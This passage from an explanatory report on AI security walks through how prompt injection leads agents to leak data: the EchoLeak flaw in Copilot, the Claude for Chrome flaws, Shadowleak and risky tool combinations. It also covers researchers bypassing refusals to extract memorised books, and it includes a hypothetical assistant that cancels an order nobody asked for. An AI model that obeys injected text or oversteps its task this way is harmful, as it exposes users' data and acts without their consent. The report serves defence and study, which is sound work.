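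The proof begins with the internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a model turns text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best guess about the source of a representation is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups of representations. This distance runs from 0 if the groups are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best guess is wrong 5% of the time. Next, untrusted text has to enter the computation behind the control decisions, because a model that excluded it couldn't answer a question about an email. Finally, training covers only a finite number of the unlimited wordings an attacker could use. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside the model's shared processing can guarantee the criterion.

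This establishes less than the word "impossible" in their abstract suggests. Nobody can guarantee how a model will handle wording that its training never covered, but it might still handle it correctly. The overlap between representations is also an assumption beyond the model's first layer. Pant and colleagues support it with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Leaked system prompts and ordinary user messages became partly distinguishable in the early layers and less so later. However, two groups with no overlap could produce similar figures on the measure they used.

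A model could also meet the criterion while obeying every email that openly asks for the contract, because such an email differs in meaning from one that doesn't, at least under the proof's narrow definition of "same meaning". The theorem is about disguised wording, which is only part of the problem. The informal argument is better, but it supports only the conclusion that nobody can currently promise that a model will never follow an injected instruction. It doesn't establish how often that happens, which could be once in ten attempts or once in a million.

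OpenAI accepted much the same conclusion two weeks after the NCSC's article. It compared prompt injection to online scams, called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and said the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees "challenging". The admission carries some weight because OpenAI was selling a browser agent exposed to this risk. The comparison with scams also implies a gentler standard than the comparison with databases, since companies employ people even though people fall for scams. OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

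One reply to the argument is that training can make failures rare enough to tolerate. OpenAI uses a model to search for injections that work, trains its agent to ignore them, and repeats the process. Results have improved a good deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model had two extra layers of protection around it, and that 3.7% succeeded without them. Some caution is warranted because *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier defences did worse under more thorough testing than their inventors had reported.

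A low failure rate also protects less against an attacker than against chance errors. Suppose one hostile email in a thousand succeeds. An attacker who sends 3,000 of them, each with an independent chance, has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). An attacker who can practise privately on the same product may do better still, and can then send the emails that worked to every other customer. Reusing an attack this way is harder against human employees, because they differ in what fools them.

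The other reply is that a system can be safe even though its model is fallible. If ordinary software blocks any message to an address outside the company until the employee approves it, the contract won't be sent even if the stranger's email fools the model completely, provided the employee reads the request before clicking. The theorem of Pant and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it explicitly excludes systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls. They compare the situation to buffer overflows, an old flaw that lets an attacker's data run as program code. Containing those took about three decades and several layers of protection, none of which was enough alone.

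This second reply seems stronger than the first on actions, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it does much less to protect the content of answers. If the stranger's email leads the assistant to report the wrong delivery date, the assistant has misused no permission and there is no tool call for the software to block, so the employee discovers the error only when the lorry doesn't arrive.

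### Criminal use in 2026

For the first few years, nearly all public examples of prompt injection came from researchers and pranksters. Researchers have continued, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four teams that defeated AI agents within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw. By then, criminals were also trying prompt injection.

That month the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which suggests that some of them expect to use the method repeatedly or to sell it. In October another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails that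 targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Even if an employee spots the scam and leaves the email in the inbox, the assistant may read it later during an unrelated task.

These findings are good evidence that people are attempting prompt injection but poor evidence of harm, because hidden text on a website doesn't show that any agent acted on it or that anyone lost money, and both companies sell protection against such threats. The findings also don't show how common the attacks are. A low success rate may not discourage attackers much, though, since adding a hidden passage to a phishing email they were going to send anyway takes almost no extra effort.

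## Unauthorised access through an assistant's own permissions

Data can reach the wrong person even when every login and permission check works correctly. Suppose a stranger's email leads a company's assistant to send the stranger a contract. The assistant works under the account of an employee who has signed in with the right password. The employee is allowed to open the mailbox and the contract and to write to outside addresses, so the assistant is too. The checks confirm that the employee has permission, but not that the employee wanted the contract sent. This is unauthorised access because nobody entitled to share the contract agreed to share it.

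### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and choose the file where it saved debugging information. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file chose it for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

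The compiler had permissions from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to indicate whose permissions it was using for a particular file. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy, the term that David C applies to language models.

| | Tymshare | The company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Person without permission | A customer | A stranger |
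| What that person supplies | The name of a file | A passage in an email |
| Permission the deputy misuses | Writing in the system directory | The employee's access to files and outgoing email |
| Result | Loss of the billing records | Disclosure of the contract |

Hardy points out that the code for saving debugging output was originally correct and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Having the compiler check file names against a list of sensitive files wouldn't have worked well, because the list would have needed updating with every new sensitive file and some people had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare instead let the compiler specify which of its two permissions it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

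Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not direct output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, recommends capabilities for AI agents in its essay *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

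The programmers of Tymshare's compiler knew which output belonged to the customer and which to the company, and lacked only a way to specify this to the operating system. But a model can mistake the stranger's passage for part of the employee's request, because both arrive in the same sequence of text. So even if the assistant had to state whose permission it was using to send the contract, a deceived model would name the employee.

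### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one of them blocks this route:

- An agent without access to private data has nothing worth stealing. A stranger's web page might still lead it to send a message, but the message couldn't contain the contract.
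- If no untrusted content reaches the agent, the attacker can't give it instructions. This requires excluding every source that an outsider can write to, including shared documents that outsiders can edit.
- If the agent can't send anything out, it may follow the attacker's instructions and collect the contract, but the contract stays inside the company.

These conditions are hard to remove from an office assistant. A mailbox supplies two of them, because it holds private messages and anyone who knows the address can add to it. Data can also leave in many ways. Willison notes that an agent can leak data through any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

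Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this problem since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. This makes sense for vendors, because customers want an assistant that can read both their data and outside material. But the model can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete the contract or misreport its contents.

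Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick any agent with all three features. Models have since become better at ignoring injected instructions, so an attack on such an agent can still succeed but is no longer almost certain to.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can access the same emails and files as its user. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and customers didn't have to do anything (Field Effect, 2025, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

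The attacker's only contact with the company was an email to an employee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, in the researchers' test, this email led Copilot to retrieve data from outside the email and put it into an outgoing request that an attacker could observe. Reports called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to use Copilot later, as the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) makes clear, but employees who have Copilot would be expected to use it. The researchers got past several protections that Copilot already had, including a detector for injected instructions.

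Copilot's permission system worked as intended throughout. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. They called the problem an "LLM scope violation". In Hardy's terms, Copilot was the deputy, and the email's author used it to reach files that only the employee could open.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the official record, which contains two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both organisations rated the attack as simple, possible over a network and a serious threat to confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk to data integrity.

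Microsoft, which runs the service and was in the best position to know, reported no known exploitation against customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none when it assessed the flaw three days after publication. Still, this kind of theft leaves fewer traces than a break-in, because the recorded activity is an employee's assistant opening files that the employee is allowed to open.

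### The flaws disclosed in July 2026

Claude for Chrome, one of the four agents that Constantin covered in July 2026, is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act inside the user's browser. It has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Researchers at Manifold Security found that it didn't check whether a click came from a person. Another browser extension could generate a false click and make Claude for Chrome start a task with the user's access to Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

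The attack exploited ordinary software that acted on a request without checking who had made it, so it needed no hidden text to mislead the model. The other extension did have to be able to run a script on Anthropic's site, claude.ai, already (The Hacker News, 2026). By default the user still had to approve the task, but in the "Act without asking" mode the data could leave Gmail without the user seeing anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high in the default mode and critical in the other.

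Anthropic's response was partial. In May it had dealt with a related flaw, ClaudeBleed, by restricting outside requests to a fixed set of tasks. It acknowledged Manifold's reports within a day and then closed them as resolved. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports the researchers' objection that the restriction limited which tasks could be requested but not who could request them. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, the version of 7 July, eight updates later, still contained the faulty code. The restriction reduces the damage because a false click can't start an arbitrary task, but the permitted tasks include reading the user's email, which is probably what an attacker wants most.

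Another of the four disclosures, according to a summary by the security company Adversa AI, concerned ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to a user's other services. In August the security company Zenity demonstrated further attacks on browser agents. Calcalist reported that an email could lead Claude for Chrome to share a user's Google Drive with an attacker, and that a calendar invitation could lead Perplexity's browser, Comet, to expose local files and a password manager. These demonstrations show how much a hijacked agent can reach when the browser is already logged in to the user's accounts, but they came from companies that sell protection for agents and don't show that criminals had used the same methods.

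### Who could give permission, and did they?

Cases with no obvious thief are harder. In each one, it helps to ask who was entitled to give permission and whether they gave it.

Suppose an employee asks about pay rises, and the assistant summarises a salary file that only the personnel department is allowed to read. The head of personnel could have permitted this but didn't, so the employee has gained unauthorised access, perhaps without realising it. This can happen when the assistant searches with its own account instead of the employee's, and the software checks only the assistant's permissions. The employee can then get summaries of every file the assistant's account can open, including files the employee is not allowed to open. To prevent this, the assistant should use only files that both the employee and its own account are allowed to open.

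Copilot avoids this mistake by following the user's existing permissions, but those permissions may be too generous. Someone might have saved the salary file years ago in a folder open to all staff, where nobody came across it. Copilot's document search can find it in seconds when an employee asks a general question about pay. This problem is known as oversharing, and technically the assistant hasn't exceeded anyone's permissions. The access is authorised if the head of personnel chose to open the folder to all staff, however unwisely. If a junior clerk opened it by accident, the access is unauthorised even though the software allows it, because nobody entitled to share the salaries had agreed to it. The employee who asked the question has done nothing wrong in either case.

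Summaries can also expose confidential information because they are new text without the original file's restrictions. If a personnel manager asks for a summary of the salary file and the assistant saves it in a shared folder, anyone with access to the folder can read the salary information in the summary, even if they cannot open the original file.

**An agent that enters a website against the owner's wishes.** Perplexity's Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon in a customer's account, with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon (2025) complained in an October letter that Perplexity was hiding the agent's identity and putting customers' data at risk. In November it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*,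 Amazon alleged in its complaint that it had refused permission and put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier.

Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a site may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. In March 2026 a district court barred Comet's agent from Amazon on similar grounds. At the appeal hearing, according to Stockopedia, one judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

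On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Comet takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. In the Power Ventures case, by contrast, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The ruling was preliminary, and the court said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection.

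On 10 September the same court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law rather than hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then Amazon had started blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, for similar reasons.

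The court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers, but not whether the customer's permission was enough. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, argues that customers operate the tool. On this view, the agent is like any other browser, and customers who may use an account may choose the software they use it with. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which are separate businesses and have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. If this is correct, the agent needed permission from both the customer and Amazon, and it had only the customer's. Customers can let an agent see their order history, but it is less clear that they can decide which outside companies' services operate on Amazon's servers.

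An agent that runs on its provider's servers may be in a different legal position from one that works through the customer's computer. From a security point of view, it is odd for the route of the messages to matter this much, because a mistaken purchase or a leaked password does the customer the same harm either way.

**An agent can exceed its task with no attacker present.** An employee asks the assistant to find out why a delivery is late and tell the warehouse. The assistant does both, then writes to the supplier to cancel the order. The employee is entitled to cancel orders and could have told the assistant to do it, but didn't. The cancellation is therefore an unauthorised change and breaches what Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call agency control, but it isn't an attack, because nobody tried to cause it.

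An investigator of such a case will find no intruder, and better detection of hostile text would not have prevented it. The law may also treat these cases differently from attacks, since the CFAA requires intentional access and one of the judges in the Amazon case asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. For the company, though, the cause is largely the same as in the theft of the contract. The assistant had permission to do much more than the employee had asked for, and the software checked only whether it had permission.

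### Connectors, tool protocols and chains of agents

A connector links an assistant to another service, such as a mailbox or a customer database, usually after the user has signed in once. Tool protocols make such links easier by giving tools from different makers a common way to communicate with a model. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Willison objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools freely, which can bring together the three conditions for data theft even if no single vendor has made a mistake. A single tool can also supply all three, as GitHub's MCP server did when it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

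Suppose an employee has connected ten tools to an assistant. Four can read private data, five bring in outside text and three can send data out, and some do more than one of these. There are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 ways to choose one tool for each part of a theft, and one more tool that can send data out adds another 20. A company that reviews each tool separately could approve all ten and miss every combination that spans several tools. Hardy's compiler was also safe until somebody added a permission for an unrelated purpose.

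Connectors can also make data theft harder for a company to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a demonstration in which researchers used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature take data from a connected Gmail account. The attack worked in all their repeated tests. The data left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might not have recorded the transfer.

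The user delegates permissions to the assistant, which may pass them on. The crudest way to delegate is to give the agent the user's own password. The website then records the user as the visitor, and the user can't withdraw the agent's access without changing the password. This is partly why Amazon demands that agents identify themselves. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. This makes it harder for the agent to leak a password, but it can still buy the wrong thing once it has logged in.

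Longer chains of agents make it harder to trace where a request started. Suppose the employee's assistant passes a delivery problem to a logistics agent, which requests the contract from a document agent. The document agent's log shows only a request from the logistics agent, whether it started with the employee, a misunderstanding by the assistant or a sentence in the supplier's email. If the document agent releases anything that the logistics agent may read, the employee can use the chain to obtain files that they couldn't open directly.

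The safe rule is to release only files that the employee and every agent in the chain may open, which for two agents is P(e) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ P(a₂). The document agent can't apply this rule unless the request includes a record of the employee's identity. The stranger's email would still work, because the record would correctly name the employee whose assistant started the chain. The record would also have to show that the suggestion to fetch the contract came from outside the company, which is hard to establish once a model has combined the email with the employee's request.

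## Information disclosed through a model's answers

A model can disclose information by answering ordinary requests. Its answers may contain or imply something that somebody wanted to keep private, even if the model never misuses a tool or fetches a file that the user isn't allowed to open. Suppose a company trains a model on its staff's emails and builds an assistant around it. Four things could leak from that assistant.

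| What leaks | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The assistant recites a passage from an old email | Remove sensitive and repeated text before training |
| The fact that a record was in the training data | Someone works out that the model learned from a particular employee's complaint | Limit how much one record can affect the model |
| The current context | The assistant repeats its system instructions | Keep secrets out of the context |
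| The model itself | A rival trains its own model on the assistant's answers | Return less technical detail, and look for coordinated accounts |

A remedy for one of these leaks may not prevent the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation won't stop a search tool from returning too many files, and that access rules for files won't protect a password in the system instructions.

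### Memorised training text

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a piece of its training data if its weights hold that piece in some form. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces that piece in an answer. People can extract only text that the model has memorised, but it may have memorised a good deal more than anyone has managed to extract.

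In practice, researchers infer memorisation from extraction, so they have to rule out coincidence. They usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. If a fluent model had an even chance of guessing each next token of a text it had never seen, it would get five in a row right once in 32 attempts, but 50 in a row only about once in a million billion.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues first demonstrated the extraction of training data from a language model in 2021, by prompting it with the openings of passages from that data. Chatbots seldom reproduce training data when prompted this way, because their later training teaches them to answer a text rather than continue it. In 2023 Nasr and others bypassed that training in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and extracted strings of up to about 4,000 characters. By 2025 Cooper and others had extracted an entire Harry Potter book,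 nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

Commercial products add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four of them in August and September 2025. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards first? | Cost of the main phase |
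|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The shares count only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came out in the right order, so they may be too low. They can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words, then refused to continue after the first chapter. The refusal doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from its weights.

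Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama had memorised heavily, and even so most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues included a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could complete even its opening. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after those 90 days.

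These results are a poor guide to how much private text a model would reveal. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a famous novel exists online in many copies, whereas most private emails exist in only a few. However, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that rare text is not safe either.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that after further training on novels, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books. Some single word-for-word passages were more than 460 words long.

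Cooper, who also worked on the January study, accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects the percentages, which count any match of five or more words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. Each attempt began from a detailed summary of the excerpt, which could have supplied the words for a short match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes a control in which the models' output for one book matched 11% of an unrelated book on average, compared with 35% and 49% in the main experiments. The control accounts for coincidental matches but not for words supplied by the summaries, because its output came from summaries of a different book. Cooper would prefer to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would account for both.

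The paper's breakdown suggests that the headline figure is misleading for most books. When models were further trained on one author and tested on others, passages of over 50 words made up only 5.6% of the matched text, or roughly 3% of an average book. The share was much higher for some books, and in GPT-4o's output such passages covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

The study's results also suggest that teaching a model to refuse hides memorised text without removing it. The disputed measure was 92% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before its training as an assistant. Assistant training lowered it to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further training on novels raised it again to between 50% and 80%. These figures may all be too high, but the pattern would still point to the same conclusion.

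Output filters have the same limitation, and the provider must also specify what they should block. A provider can supply a list of novels, but a list of every private sentence in the training data would itself need protecting. Removing sensitive or repeated text before training is the better remedy where developers can find it.

### Who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a specific record was in a model's training set. A record's presence there can itself be private information. If a clinic trains a model on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who can tell that a certain person's notes were included learns that person's diagnosis. Many such attacks rely on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen.

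Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Several papers from 2023 and 2024 reported scores of up to 0.8. The researchers had built their test sets after the models were released, typically using text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. But newer text also mentions newer people and events. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, tested six such datasets with a simple classifier that used only which words a text contained, without any access to the model. It often outperformed the published attacks. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) showed the same flaw by giving an attack older Wikipedia articles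 that the model had not trained on. The attack still scored 0.7 at labelling them as members, because it was distinguishing old articles from new ones.

Membership inference attacks score lower in fairer tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random samples of the same data, so chance alone decided which texts each model was trained on. One of the strongest known attacks scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Repetition helped the attacker here too. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a developer who has tested for one still needs to test for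 the other.

More recent benchmarks use models whose developers have published the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares texts from before and after a fixed point in a model's training. Both groups come from the same source and differ only in whether training had reached them yet. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matched members and non-members closely, and the best of 18 attacks scored 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed scores by as much as 0.42, more than the gap between guessing and the best score on the matched groups.

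*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations for the low scores. A model trained on a text only once, among billions of others, may retain hardly any trace of it. The line between members and non-members is also blurry, because a news report outside the training data may share most of its sentences with one that is included.

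*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that people who suspect a company of training on their work can't use these attacks as evidence. Measuring an attack's false positive rate requires comparable text that the model did not train on, and a suitable sample is rarely available. Extraction is much stronger evidence, because a model can reproduce several pages of a text only if they were in its training data.

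The low scores are only partly reassuring for privacy, because an average can be low even when a few unusual records are easy to identify. Hayes and colleagues also tested typical training conditions, which are far from those at a company that repeatedly trains a model on the same few thousand emails.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

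Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from randomness the developer adds to training. The outcome is the trained model, and the guarantee also applies to every answer the model gives. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the extra record makes no difference.

At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.72. If the assistant would have a 1% chance of producing a particular sentence without a certain employee's complaint in its training data, including the complaint can raise that chance to at most 2.72%. The same bound limits membership inference. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the complaint was in the data can become at most 73% sure from the model's answers (2.72 ÷ 3.72), however many questions they ask. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148 and the limit is above 99%, so a developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε may be guaranteeing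 very little.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. At ε = 1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the same sentence appears in ten records, the limit for all ten together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a book copied many times in the training data would get practically no protection.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy because the developer has to cap each record's influence and add random noise. Suppose a company wants to publish its number of bullying complaints with ε = 1. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and halving ε would double that. Noise of 1.4 hardly matters for a company with 400 complaints, but for a department with one complaint, the published figure could easily be 0 or 3.

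Language models lose accuracy in a similar way. Noise in training leaves common patterns of language largely intact but obscures rare facts, so the model usually performs worse than one trained on the same data without noise. More data can restore some of the lost accuracy, but it can't restore facts that appear in only one record, because the method is meant to hide those. Developers mostly use a looser version of the guarantee, which adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

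### Secrets in the current context

Differential privacy does not protect text that the model reads after its training, such as the system instructions. Suppose a company's instructions let its public chatbot offer discounts of up to 15% and tell it to keep this limit confidential. A customer who keeps haggling will notice that the offers stop at 15%, without seeing the instructions. The developer wrote the instructions to shape the answers, so the answers inevitably reveal information about them. The model may also state the limit outright, despite being told not to.

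Passwords and API keys are an easier case, because the model doesn't need them. The software behind a tool can hold the key and add it to the request after the model calls the tool. Customer records can stay in a database until software has checked who is asking. Even the discount limit is better enforced by ordinary software. A customer who discovers the limit then gains little, because they can't persuade the software to approve a 20% discount.

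Documents need the same treatment, with the permission check before the search tool fetches a file.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation with a chatbot without sending a request or decrypting an answer. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant amount to its length. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see the size of each piece and when it arrives. In 2024 Weiss and others showed that token lengths alone were often enough to reconstruct an answer.

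*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. They then projected how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, and for eight models, the eavesdropper could pick out half.

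The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the classifier had handled all 11,716 unrelated questions correctly, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 3,900, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an eavesdropper watching 50,000 unrelated conversations and five about money laundering might catch one of the five and wrongly flag 13 others. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results conservatively. They tested only one topic, and the random Quora questions probably include few on related subjects such as tax evasion, which would be harder to tell apart from money laundering. However, accuracy kept improving with more data, and a real eavesdropper could gather more by watching the same person for months.

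Providers can blur the pattern in several ways:

- Adding random text of varying length to each piece hides the sizes. On a scale where 100% is perfect classification, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%.
- Sending fake packets among the real ones lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, at the price of two to three times as much traffic.

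These figures come from a model on which the fixes worked unusually badly, but even allowing for that, the reductions look small. Microsoft (2025) nevertheless says that random text lowers the risk on its own service to a level the company no longer considers practical. The projections suggest this may be because small drops in the score matter a great deal when the target conversations are rare. For models that scored between 89% and 94% without any fix, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations would have been wrong about nearly 98% of the conversations flagged.

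OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined to do so, and some never replied. Users of a service without a fix can turn streaming off, where the service allows it, or use a VPN.

### Copying the model

An attacker can try to copy a model from its answers instead of breaking in to steal the weights. The attacker may want to recover the weights themselves, or only to build a model that performs about as well.

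Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of a model's actual weights. A model's final layer turns h internal numbers into a score for each of l possible tokens, and h, the model's width, is much smaller than l. One version of Llama, for example, has an h of 4,096 and an l of 32,000. The scores therefore vary in only h independent ways, much as every colour on a screen is a mixture of three lights, and someone who sees enough scores can work out h. The method found the width of six open models almost exactly. For one of them it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and the researchers found that the model was effectively using only 757 dimensions.

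With OpenAI's approval, the researchers then recovered the entire final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from some ambiguities that don't affect the output. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. Developers keep the width secret partly because it is a clue to a model's total size. But the final layer is only a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy.

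The attack depended on features that let customers see the probabilities of likely tokens and adjust the scores. OpenAI and Google changed these features after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported the problem. This kind of leak is fairly easy to fix, because most customers want the text of an answer and do not need the numbers behind it.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has no such remedy because the answers are the product. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude without permission. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. By this count, DeepSeek, the best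 known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

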